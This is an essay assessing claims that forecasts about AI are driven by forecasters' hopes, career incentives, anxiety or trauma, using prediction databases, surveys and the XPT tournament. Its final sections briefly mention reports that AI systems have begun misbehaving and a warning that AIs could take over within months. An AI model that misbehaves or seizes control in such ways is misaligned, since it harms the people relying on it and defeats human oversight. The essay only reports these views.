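*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the strong law using a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range and the median when a source reported several experts' opinions.

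Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 predictions. They plotted the difference between that date and the date predicted for AI against the predictor's age. If the strong law were true, the differences would cluster around zero. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of zero, and they rejected the law.

Armstrong's earlier write-up, *AI timeline predictions*, gives 6 out of 37, or 16%. For that version, Kaj Sotala assumed people would live to 80, treated anyone already older as at the end of their life, and used only each person's earliest prediction. The paper's higher figures probably include more than one prediction from some people.

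Neither percentage is above the 27% in the imagined group. Suppose half of all forecasts would fall within five years of the forecaster's expected death under the strong law. Finding only six out of 37 there would then be about 3,000 times less likely under the law than if forecasters ignored their age and each had a 27% chance of landing there. Under a milder law, with 35% of forecasts in that range, the same result would be only about eight times less likely than if forecasters ignored their age.

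A window of five years either side of a forecaster's expected death doesn't quite fit the alleged motive, because a machine that arrives after the forecaster dies can't save them. In Sotala's figures, nine of the 37 dates fell in the last ten years of expected life, counting the year of death, and five fell in the ten years after it. The law predicts a difference in this direction, but 14 tosses of a fair coin would produce nine or more heads about 21% of the time. Only about half of the 37 people expected AI within their lifetimes.

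AI Impacts later checked the law in a different way, using an edited version of the database that its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. The group removed duplicates, survey averages, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and some entries that were not about general AI. It also added a few predictions, for a total of 65. The correlation between age and predicted time to AI was −0.017, almost zero.

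If everyone followed the strong law perfectly, the correlation would be −1. Forecasts also vary for many other reasons, so the correlation would be weaker even if the law were broadly true. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that the predicted dates up to 2100 have a standard deviation of 26 years. If forecasts scattered that widely around the law's line, and ages were spread evenly from 30 to 70, the correlation would be about −0.4.

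With 65 predictions, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.017 runs from about −0.26 to +0.23. This interval is narrow enough to reject the strong law, but not a mild tendency. If each extra year of age shortened forecasts by four months, the expected correlation would be about −0.15, which is within that interval. A few very distant predictions could also hide an effect, since correlations are sensitive to extreme values. In the edited data, the average date by which people thought AI more likely than not was 2067, thirty years later than the median.

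The database relied on public predictions, which should have made the law look truer than it is, because someone who thinks AI is a century away has less reason to make a public prediction. AI Impacts compared these predictions with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later.

The best remaining defence of the law is that these tests were about the wrong technology. Maes had collected predictions of uploading, which would directly save the person uploaded. Human-level AI might not save anyone, and AI Impacts accepts that the law could hold for uploading but not for AI. It suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. A more specific test would be whether age affects forecasts more among these optimists. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to want it in their lifetimes, so if the older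 people in that group also predict a shorter wait, the hope of rescue can't be the explanation.

### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala did find a cluster of predictions, with 34 of the 95 putting human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. This suggests a less flattering motive than fear of death. A forecaster who says "twenty years" will be, in the words of *AI timeline predictions*, "safely retired by the time it (doesn't) come to pass", and in the meantime gets credit for working on something important.

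But if forecasters chose dates to outlast their careers, older forecasters would give shorter forecasts. A 60-year-old who expects to retire at 65 could avoid professional embarrassment with a forecast of six years, while a 30-year-old would need one of more than 35. The near-zero correlation between age and forecast length therefore counts against this charge as well as against the Maes-Garreau law.

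An accuser could reply that twenty years is long enough for everyone to forget the forecast. That would explain why people of all ages cluster around that figure, but so would a preference for round numbers or an honest belief that AI is a few decades away. To separate these explanations, someone could ask half of a group for a private forecast and tell the other half that a newspaper will check theirs in twenty years. If fear of being caught out matters, the second half should choose later dates.

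Some of the cluster may also come from how Armstrong turned vague statements into years. AI Impacts points out that under the midpoint rule, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could count as forecasts 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. When AI Impacts applied its own rules to the statements, the median date moved from 2030 to 2037.

### The spreadsheet error

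Another reason Armstrong and Sotala suspected a psychological cause was that their graphs of expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical. The cluster contained 34% of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 39% of the 33 they classed as non-expert. If years of work on AI made no difference to people's forecasts, perhaps everyone was relying on the same mental habits. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in 2014.

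The comparison was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) points out that the published spreadsheet has no column for whether someone is an expert. It does have columns for how people reached their predictions, including one for "expert authority", which seems to cover both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. In the spreadsheet, 62 predictions have that label and 33 do not, matching the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong must have misread the column.

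As a result, an expert who gave reasons for a prediction could count as a non-expert. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups, and so did Rodney Brooks, who had told the story about Maes. People in both groups accounted for only a little over 10% of the data, but others were in the wrong group. Grace noticed about ten obviously doubtful classifications and about thirty more entries that were doubtful for other reasons.

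AI Impacts had already sorted the predictors by occupation, separating researchers who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from other AI researchers. The median dates below come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, and the percentages come from a new analysis that Armstrong contributed to Grace's post.

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
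|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

These groups do not look alike. The samples are tiny, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000, but the 18-year gap between the two kinds of researcher is hard to reconcile with a habit that everyone shares. (It doesn't show that AGI researchers know more. People who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.)

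Armstrong still saw a tendency in every group except the "others" to predict that AI would arrive in 10 to 25 years. But only 36% of predictions across all groups fell in that 15-year range. In the original data, the same percentage fell in a range of only ten years, so the cluster is less striking after the corrections.

The error does not affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law, because the test used people's ages, not the misread column. Grace could find the error only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their spreadsheet. Publication also let AI Impacts remove the duplicates, reinterpret the dates and calculate the correlation with age. Nobody can do any of this for Maes's plot, which is still the most impressive evidence for the law.

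### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of the database's problems, because everyone answers the same question at about the same time and the researchers choose whom to invite. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the largest survey with a relevant breakdown. It received responses in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

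The paper breaks these forecasts down by seniority but not by age. If the strong law were true, people who had been in the field 20 years longer, and so were usually about 20 years older, should have named dates about 20 years sooner. Neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect. The comparison by time in the field included only 208 people, split into four groups, so it could have missed a small effect. A reader who plotted answers from the 2022 survey against years of experience found a slight trend the other way, with more experienced researchers predicting later dates.

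The wording of the question mattered far more. In 2023, some participants estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others estimated the probability for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The first figure falls inside Armstrong and Sotala's cluster, but the second falls well outside it. When the question was about the automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same event, the date moved to 2116, when almost all the respondents will be dead. If forecasters were choosing dates so that AI would rescue them, or so that they could retire before anyone checked, their forecasts would presumably not depend so much on the wording.

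AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods mentions another round in 2024, with results "coming soon". Breaking those results down by year of birth would be a better test than breaking them down by seniority, which is only a rough guide to age. Under the strong law, researchers born in 1965 should expect AI about 25 years sooner than those born in 1990.

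## The charge that fear of AI comes from an anxious temperament

The Maes-Garreau law attributes people's AI forecasts to hope. People who expect a catastrophe face the opposite accusation, that they are anxious by nature and AI is just their current worry. This charge is easier to test than most because psychologists already measure neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards worry and other negative emotions. They usually do so by asking people how well various descriptions fit them.

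If the charge is true, anxious people should assign a higher probability to an AI catastrophe than calm people with the same information. They should also assign higher probabilities to unrelated dangers, since an anxious temperament isn't specific to AI. A person's forecast should rise and fall with their anxiety even when there is no news about AI. The only prediction about accuracy is that worried forecasters should do worse on resolved questions, at least on those about bad events.

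### Personality and fear of AI

In *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano looked for a link between personality and fear of AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Hedrih (2026) describes the method in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. The researchers recruited 402 US adults online in June 2023 and had a randomly chosen group talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. All participants then rated statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" and filled in questionnaires about personality, self-esteem, social skills and loneliness.

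Most participants disagreed with the bleakest statements. As the charge predicts, people who were more neurotic or lonelier viewed AI's large-scale impact less favourably, while people who were more agreeable, more socially confident or more familiar with technology viewed it more favourably.

But the participants rated statements, some of which begin with "I worry", and made no forecasts. The personality questionnaire measures neuroticism by asking people whether they are "anxious, easily upset" and whether they are "calm, emotionally stable". Some of the link may therefore exist only because people who call themselves anxious also say that they worry. Someone who constantly worries about a danger may give it a 1% chance when a calmer person gives it 30%.

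The link could also be very small. Guingrich and Graziano's abstract gives its direction but not its size. In a sample of 402, a correlation of 0.10 is enough for statistical significance, but it would account for 1% of the variation in people's views.

The study's participants were also ordinary members of the public, many of whom had presumably thought little about AI catastrophe before. Mood may affect their answers much more than it affects the forecast of someone who has studied the subject for years. The study also doesn't show whether the anxiety or the fear of AI came first, since becoming convinced that AI might kill everyone you know could make you anxious.

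Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, studied people much closer to those the charge is aimed at. About 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, answered a survey advertised on the forum LessWrong. They scored higher than a general-population sample on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap in neuroticism. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to the field.

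The comparison is rough because the general-population scores came from the paper that validated the questionnaire, not from people similar to the researchers. Most of the researchers were men under 30. Comparing them only with other men would probably widen the gap, because men usually score lower on neuroticism than women, but young people usually score higher than older people, so comparing them only with people their age would probably narrow it.

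A more serious problem is that anxiety might affect who becomes an alignment researcher without affecting anyone's forecast. Suppose two programmers both think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. The anxious one can't stop thinking about the risk and goes into alignment research, while the calm one keeps her job. If this happens often, alignment researchers will be more neurotic than other programmers, even though the two groups have the same beliefs about AI.

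Comparing alignment researchers with each other avoids some of this problem. Berg and colleagues found that personality traits and moral values predicted researchers' positions on several alignment questions better than chance. The most useful predictor of support for pausing or dramatically slowing AI development was how much a researcher valued liberty, not how neurotic they were. The leaders of alignment organisations, who made up 18% of the sample, tended to be very optimistic by temperament. Berg and colleagues published the anonymised data, so anyone can check whether more neurotic researchers are also more pessimistic about solving alignment.

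Temperament would have to affect forecasts enormously to explain the disagreement about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. By the end of the project, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The median sceptic gave 0.12%. Expressed as odds, the first estimate is about 200 times the second.

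Suppose that each standard deviation of pessimism about AI multiplies a person's forecast odds by ten, and that neuroticism correlates with pessimism at 0.2. A person one standard deviation more neurotic than average would then typically give odds about 1.6 times as high, turning a forecast of 1% into 1.6%. Now suppose that the correlation is 0.5 and the concerned group is two standard deviations more neurotic than the sceptics, an extraordinary difference in personality. Their odds would be ten times as high, which would still leave a factor of 20 to explain.

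### Other dangers

If an anxious temperament makes people fear AI, it should make them fear other things too. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychology studies, asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible harms from AI, including job losses, deepfakes, weaponised drones and superintelligence. Travis M. reports in *What concerns people about AI?* that people who were more concerned about one harm tended to be more concerned about the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a single factor explained about 50% of the variation in the answers.

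The correlations between the answers and the share of variation explained by the largest factor are nearly the same fact, though Travis M. treats them as two pieces of evidence for a general level of concern. If every pair of 16 answers has a correlation of 0.48, the largest factor has to explain (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16, or about 51%, of the variation.

All 16 harms come from AI, so the single factor may have nothing to do with temperament. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful has a reason to be more concerned about jobs, weapons and surveillance together, and so does someone who distrusts the companies building it. To test the charge, a researcher would have to measure neuroticism and also ask about dangers unrelated to AI, such as earthquakes and burglary. If people who are concerned about AI aren't unusually concerned about burglary, a general tendency to worry is a poor explanation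 for their concern about AI.

One result in the same survey seems to be weak evidence against the charge. Travis M. compared people's concern about AI's effects on society with their concern about its effects on their own lives, and found that 43% were more concerned about society and only 2.4% about themselves. An anxious temperament would presumably make people worry about their own lives as well. The evidence is weak because the comparison covers the whole sample and doesn't show how anxious people differ from calm ones.

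UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* describes a survey by Matthew Billet and colleagues that covered a wider range of dangers. About a third of the 1,409 religiously diverse Americans surveyed agreed that the world would end within their lifetime. Those who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw greater risk from economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological threats.

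This link is partly a matter of logic, even though it looks like the general fearfulness that the charge predicts. Anyone who thinks that humans will soon end the world must think that at least one human activity is very dangerous. Billet and colleagues also found large differences between religious denominations. For example, end-of-world beliefs generally became less common with age, but not among evangelical Protestants or Muslims. People can learn from their religion that the end is near without being anxious, and some of them expect the end to be good.

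The XPT has the most relevant data, because its participants gave probabilities they had thought about for months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, estimates of different risks were highly correlated, so participants who gave higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe also tended to give higher ones for catastrophes from engineered diseases and nuclear weapons.

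The charge predicts this correlation, which counts against the idea that worried forecasters have nothing in common except their views on AI. But the institute didn't measure anxiety, and several other things could produce the same correlation. A forecaster might believe that any large shock could destroy civilisation. Another might be reluctant to write very small numbers, and a forecaster who never goes below 1% will give a high estimate for every kind of extinction.

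In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether the odds themselves or the examples of unlikely events shown with them caused the difference. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed views. But even a much smaller effect could make some people look fearful about everything.

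A researcher could separate these explanations by asking the same people about common personal misfortunes and about rare good events unrelated to AI, such as an exceptionally mild hurricane season.

| Reason for a high estimate of AI catastrophe | Estimates for nuclear war and pandemics | Estimates for burglary and illness | Estimates for rare good events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious temperament | High | High | Normal or low |
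| Belief that civilisation is fragile | High | Normal | Normal |
| Reluctance to write very small numbers | High | Normal | High |
| Beliefs about AI in particular | Normal | Normal | Normal |

The correlations in the XPT make the bottom row less likely as a complete explanation, but they don't distinguish between the other three.

Rosenberg and colleagues provide some evidence against general gloominess as an explanation for the concerned group's forecasts. They asked both the concerned group and the sceptics about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human wellbeing. The median forecast was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The concerned group's odds were therefore only about 1.6 times as high as the sceptics', compared with about 200 times for an existential catastrophe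 by 2100.

If the concerned participants were just more prone to expect the worst, they should have been much more pessimistic about the next thousand years too. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. An accuser could reply that anxiety makes dangers seem closer, not just more likely. That is a reasonable hypothesis but a different charge, and if it is true, anxious people should also expect the next pandemic or war too soon. With only 11 people in each group, the medians are imprecise.

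Rosenberg and colleagues found that many disagreements about AI came from broader differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A person can hold either outlook without being anxious, although temperament might influence which starting point they find natural. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of the disagreement comes from causes other than argument and evidence.

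### When a person's anxiety changes

None of these studies can show whether a person's forecast changes with their anxiety, because none of them tracked both over time. A researcher could ask the same people every month how anxious they are and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. But alarming news about AI might raise both numbers, and the researcher could mistake a reasonable response to evidence for an effect of anxiety.

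An experiment could avoid this problem by changing people's anxiety without giving them information about AI. Suppose 600 people with considered views on AI are waiting for treatment for panic attacks or social anxiety. The researcher randomly chooses half to begin treatment now and the rest to begin in three months. At the start and again after three months, everyone estimates the chances of an AI catastrophe, some unrelated dangers and some rare good events. Both groups see the same AI news, and the therapists avoid discussing AI.

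If anxiety inflates forecasts, treating people for anxiety should lower their estimates of AI catastrophe compared with those of people still waiting for treatment. It should also lower their estimates of other dangers, but not of good events. If the treatment makes people much calmer and their forecasts stay the same, that would count against the charge.

The experiment needs hundreds of people because the effect is probably small. Suppose treatment lowers anxiety by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of anxiety raises forecasts by a fifth of a standard deviation. Treatment would then lower forecasts by only a tenth of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting this from the final forecasts alone, the researcher would need almost 1,600 people in each group. If people's first and final forecasts have a correlation of 0.9, adjusting for the first forecasts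 reduces the number to about 300 in each group.

A result from people seeking treatment might not apply to people with ordinary levels of anxiety, but it would still be much better evidence than a personality test taken once. Researchers could also adapt the design to test the related theory that trauma drives fear of AI doom.

### Are worried forecasters less accurate?

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 XPT questions that had resolved and compared participants' accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far gives limited evidence about whose views on long-term risk are most credible.

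This counts against a strong form of the charge. If worried people were so anxious that they reasoned badly about everything, they should have scored clearly worse. Even if the comparison included all 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to +0.15, so correlations well outside this range are unlikely.

But the true relationship between worry and forecasting skill could be stronger, because a score on 38 questions depends partly on luck. If only 30% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of about 0.28 would appear as 0.15. The questions also made it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued, so a simple rule that nothing would change did at least as well as the individual forecasters.

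Ordinary accuracy scores are also poor at detecting whether someone exaggerates the probability of disasters, as anxious people supposedly do. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a disaster a 5% chance, a calm one gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.0001, a difference of 0.0024. Now suppose they give an ordinary event 60% and 50%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.25, a difference of 0.09, which is more than 37 times as large. The worried forecaster could overstate the probability of every disaster fivefold and still get a better overall score by being slightly more accurate on a few ordinary questions.

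A better test would use only questions about bad events and measure the signed error. It would need many such questions. If 38 independent disasters each have a 1% chance, the probability that none happens is 68%, but if each has a 5% chance, it is 14%. Seeing no disasters would therefore favour the calm forecaster's 1% over 5% by a likelihood ratio of about 5. With 100 disasters, the ratio would be about 62.

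Some of the XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will be more useful for this purpose. They include whether nuclear weapons will have caused many casualties, and how many international health emergencies will have killed at least 10,000 people. The institute reports that experts and superforecasters both expected about two such emergencies. But the experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, compared with the superforecasters' 1%. If a general tendency to expect disaster explained that difference, the experts should have expected more emergencies too.

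The most and least worried participants also agreed surprisingly well on shorter-range questions about AI. Karger and colleagues found that people who were strongly convinced of the danger from AI made unusually extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range. This fits their suggestion that people look for confirmation, at least when nobody will soon prove them wrong. The reader who proposed giving participants a personality test suggested instead that neuroticism gives people a general sense that the world is dangerous, which affects their forecasts most when they have little other information.

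Both explanations are possible, but the pattern would also appear if the two sides agreed about the next few years and honestly disagreed about what will happen when AI becomes much more capable than humans. An anxious temperament should affect at least some short-term forecasts of bad events, unless the accuser can explain in advance why it wouldn't.

Another XPT result seems to favour calm forecasters. Participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, and Karger and colleagues report that people strongly convinced of AI risk overestimated how worried others were. This may be because worried people have poor judgement, or because people commonly assume that others agree with them. Most participants gave low estimates of extinction, so someone with a low estimate could predict the others well just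 by assuming that they thought the same.

On the other side, a reader of the institute's announcement looked at forecasters whom the writer Scott Alexander had singled out for strong performance. The forecasting team Samotsvety, the combined forecasts of the website Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. Forecasters with excellent records can therefore be worried about AI, but this doesn't show that worry is associated with accuracy. The reader admitted that there are very few of these cases and that they may have been easier to notice because they supported the reader's own view.

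The near-zero correlations also don't support the reverse charge, that people who aren't worried are in denial. If denial made people bad at forecasting in general, the participants with the lowest estimates of risk should have had the worst scores, but they didn't. A denier would typically give real dangers too low a probability, and overall scores are also bad at detecting that mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 20 independent disasters that really have a 5% chance. There is a 36% probability that none of them happens, in which case the forecaster scores better than someone who gave the correct figure.

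## The proposal to reconsider fears of AI doom in 2028

People who accuse others of bias seldom name a date for checking the accusation. Valentine (2025) did so in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted on LessWrong in June 2025. Valentine co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. He suspects that emotional pain from infancy drives much of the talk about AI doom, and he asked readers to help work out in advance what would show whether he was right, and to look again in January 2028.

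Valentine includes himself in the charge. He writes on his LessWrong profile that by 2012 he had been trying to save the world for about a decade, and that in 2020 he realised he had been using the fear of the world ending "like an addictive drug".

### The alleged mechanism

Valentine's parents had lived through warnings about unbreathable air, overpopulation, the Y2K bug and the end of the Mayan calendar. His father thought that people who can't face their own deaths project that fear onto the world and see plausible problems as threats to everyone's existence.

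Valentine suspects a cause in infancy. Suppose a baby is distressed because nobody holds it, before it has any concept of people or time. It can't remember the pain as an event, so the pain affects how the whole world seems. As an adult, this person finds the world horrifying and tries to convey that with whatever ideas are available, including sound arguments about AI. When friends agree that the situation is terrifying, the person feels heard but not comforted, so describes the horror again, more forcefully. A community of such people could talk itself into ever deeper despair.

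Valentine thinks AI is a real problem. His best guess is that the doom is "exaggerated but not fabricated". He also told readers that he wasn't attached to the trauma theory. His broader claim was that frightening predictions spread partly because they are frightening.

A friend of Valentine's compared the result to a Shepard tone, a sound made of several notes, an octave apart, that rise together. As the highest note fades out, a new low one fades in, so the pitch seems to climb for ever without getting any higher. Valentine expected people in 2028 to say that AGI was taking a little longer than they had thought but was now really just around the corner.

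He admitted that if he was wrong, it might be hard to prove, and that people confident in their view of AI could sensibly ignore his idea as "a hard-to-falsify distraction". He therefore didn't ask anyone to calm down in 2025. He compared his post to a stop-loss order, in which an investor tells a broker in advance to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. The investor decides before losing money, when it is easier to think clearly.

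### What would we see?

In the comments, Valentine asked what people should expect to see if the focus on doom came from emotional distress rather than an accurate view of the situation. He argued that good arguments for doom could not settle the question, because clever people in distress would also come up with good arguments.

That is true of arguments, but not of all evidence. One reader pointed out that many experts had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and that AI systems had begun to misbehave in ways that people worried about AI had predicted. Distress on LessWrong might explain why people there found the theory persuasive, but it would not explain the AI systems' behavior.

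Another reader objected that there could be both distress and danger, or neither. Valentine's own analogy illustrates this. Someone trapped in a burning building may have a panic attack, which makes it harder to escape but has no bearing on whether the building is on fire.

The most useful answer came from a reader who thought the evidence was already available. Forecasting when AGI will arrive is exciting, but the reader thought it mattered less for strategy than its popularity suggested. Research on the inner workings of AI models is important but emotionally dull. If distress drives the community, we would expect it to spend too much time on forecasting and too little on this research. The reader's impression was that most of the people involved fit this description, and that a second group was thinking strategically. This test can be run now, but it requires agreement on how much attention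 each topic deserves, and people who disagree about AI will probably disagree about that too.

### Objections to 2028

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Valentine had chosen the wrong year. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive around 2032 to 2037. He estimated that about 80% of the registered predictions gave no reason to reconsider in 2028.

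Valentine had been thinking of the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published that April, in which AI overtakes humans during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less could still think AGI will probably arrive after 2028.

Valentine answered that he hadn't known this, because almost everyone he heard was worried about the next few years. A reader thought this was a natural mistake, since the shortest forecasts get the most publicity. Habryka agreed that the coverage was lopsided but saw a good reason for it, since governments have to act now if AGI is coming soon. Someone else replied that this might justify the attention but probably didn't cause it. The exchange partly supports Valentine's broader claim about which predictions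 spread, but not the theory about infancy.

Another objection was that an uneventful 2028 would be weak evidence about danger. If progress turns out to be slow, people should expect AGI later, but they will have learned almost nothing about whether it will be safe. The obvious way to find out is to build a superintelligence without solving the alignment problem and see what happens, which the reader compared to "pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded". Evidence that is safer to gather might include a slowdown in algorithmic progress even while AI writes much of the code.

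A third reader predicted that both sides would feel vindicated in 2028. Valentine would think that worried people never change their minds, and the worried people would think they had been right to ignore him, since they had never been sure that doom would come by 2028. Someone else, who works with language models, said that their own models of "AI Doom" and "AI fizzle" made many of the same predictions for the next few years.

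Suppose the chance of reaching January 2028 without a catastrophe is 99% if distress is inflating the fear, as Valentine charges, and 90% if the fear is well founded. Reaching that date without a catastrophe would then favour Valentine's charge by a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1, which would raise the charge's probability from 50% to only 52%.

Valentine accepted that he had failed to engage with people's registered predictions. But he had expected 2028 to look worse, not fine, and wanted a way to tell whether things really were worse or only felt worse. He offered one prediction, that if distress distorts people's views, the arrival dates they forecast should keep proving too early on average. He thought this test would be slow and noisy.

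It would also fail to identify the cause, because people who long for AGI might name early dates too, without any distress. One missed date is also weak evidence, as a reader illustrated with self-driving cars. Suppose the median forecast in 2025 is that most new cars will drive themselves by 2027, and in 2028 the median forecast is 2030. Few people would bet their savings against 2030 just because the earlier forecast was wrong.

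Other readers suggested 2032, 2034 or a date by which the community was 99% sure that doom would have come. Valentine disliked waiting so long because, if he was right, people would suffer needlessly in the meantime. He said that if nobody could tell for at least a decade, it would start to sound like astrology.

### How the proposal does as a fair test

Valentine's proposal meets one of the five requirements for a fair test by setting a fixed date. In his reply about arrival dates, he also gives a direction of error.

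Valentine also names a cause, early trauma, but nobody can measure it. People can't remember what happened to them before they could think in words, and on his account they can't notice the effect in themselves. One reader claimed to be more traumatised and grim than most people on LessWrong, yet expected AGI much later than they did. Valentine counted this as only a little evidence against his theory, because most kinds of trauma don't lead to fear of AI, just as most don't lead to alcoholism. That may be so, but an accuser who hasn't said which kinds lead to fear of AI can wait to see a person's forecast before deciding whether their trauma counts.

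Valentine gave an extreme example. Doctors had reported that cold water in one ear made some patients give up absurd beliefs for a few minutes, and that the patients later denied having done so. According to Valentine, Eliezer Yudkowsky tried it and reported no important change of mind, and people pointed out that the theory predicted he would say this. Their point was fair, and it means that his report was not evidence either way and that someone else should have been there to record what happened.

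The proposal has no comparison group. A reader asked whether Valentine would still suspect trauma if *AI 2027* had been written by people with no connection to LessWrong. He said he didn't know who wrote it, but thought he would. If he would suspect trauma in outsiders as readily as in people connected with LessWrong, comparing the two groups can't test his claim.

Valentine also didn't specify a result that would count against him. His condition for reconsidering was that the situation in 2028 "feels basically like it does today". He said he didn't know how to define this precisely and hoped readers would help, but they mostly argued about the year. The word "feels" is a particular problem because his theory is that people's feelings about AI are unreliable.

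One reader complained that the trauma theory was too much like Lewis's Bulverism. Valentine replied that he wanted clear signs that would show whether he was right or wrong. That is the correct response to the complaint, but he didn't have the signs yet.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Valentine noticed another difficulty himself. If the events in *AI 2027* don't happen, its defenders could say that the warning worked.

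Y2K, one of the scares on his parents' list, has the same ambiguity. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. We would expect this if the danger was exaggerated, but also if it was serious and the programmers fixed it. We can distinguish these explanations by checking what happened to software that nobody corrected. The warnings were justified if it failed badly and overdone if it mostly kept working.

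Nobody can compare our world with one in which people ignored the warnings about AI. But a warning can prevent a disaster only if people act on it, such as by passing a law or postponing a training run, and these actions leave records. If nobody did anything that could have slowed AI down, the defence that warnings prevented a disaster fails.

Forecasters can also make their predictions conditional. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, also campaigns for a slowdown, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. It is reasonable for them to try to make their own condition false, but someone else should therefore decide what counts as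 a substantial slowdown.

### From mid-2025 to December 2026

When Valentine wrote his post, several of his critics expected little to happen in AI over the next few years. One thought 2028 would most likely look much like 2025. Another expected language models to stall before then, if they hadn't already. Kokotajlo wrote in the comments that his own timelines had lengthened by about a year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. But by November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the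 scenario.

Many forecasters reacted. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects other revisions, including a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AIs could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

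January 2028 will almost certainly not be "basically like" June 2025, so nobody will have to reconsider anything under the plain reading of Valentine's condition. But he also wrote that people should reconsider if they saw more evidence of "increasing direness" than of actual doom. Under that reading, the condition already holds, because people are more alarmed and there has been no catastrophe. People on either side could choose the reading that suits them.

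One way to choose between them is to measure AI itself, just as someone who suspects that a Shepard tone's rise is an illusion can measure its frequencies. If alarm about AI rises while measurements of AI stay flat, Valentine's comparison is a good one. In 2026 the measurements rose too. This doesn't show that the alarm is the right size, but it does give the increase a cause other than infancy.

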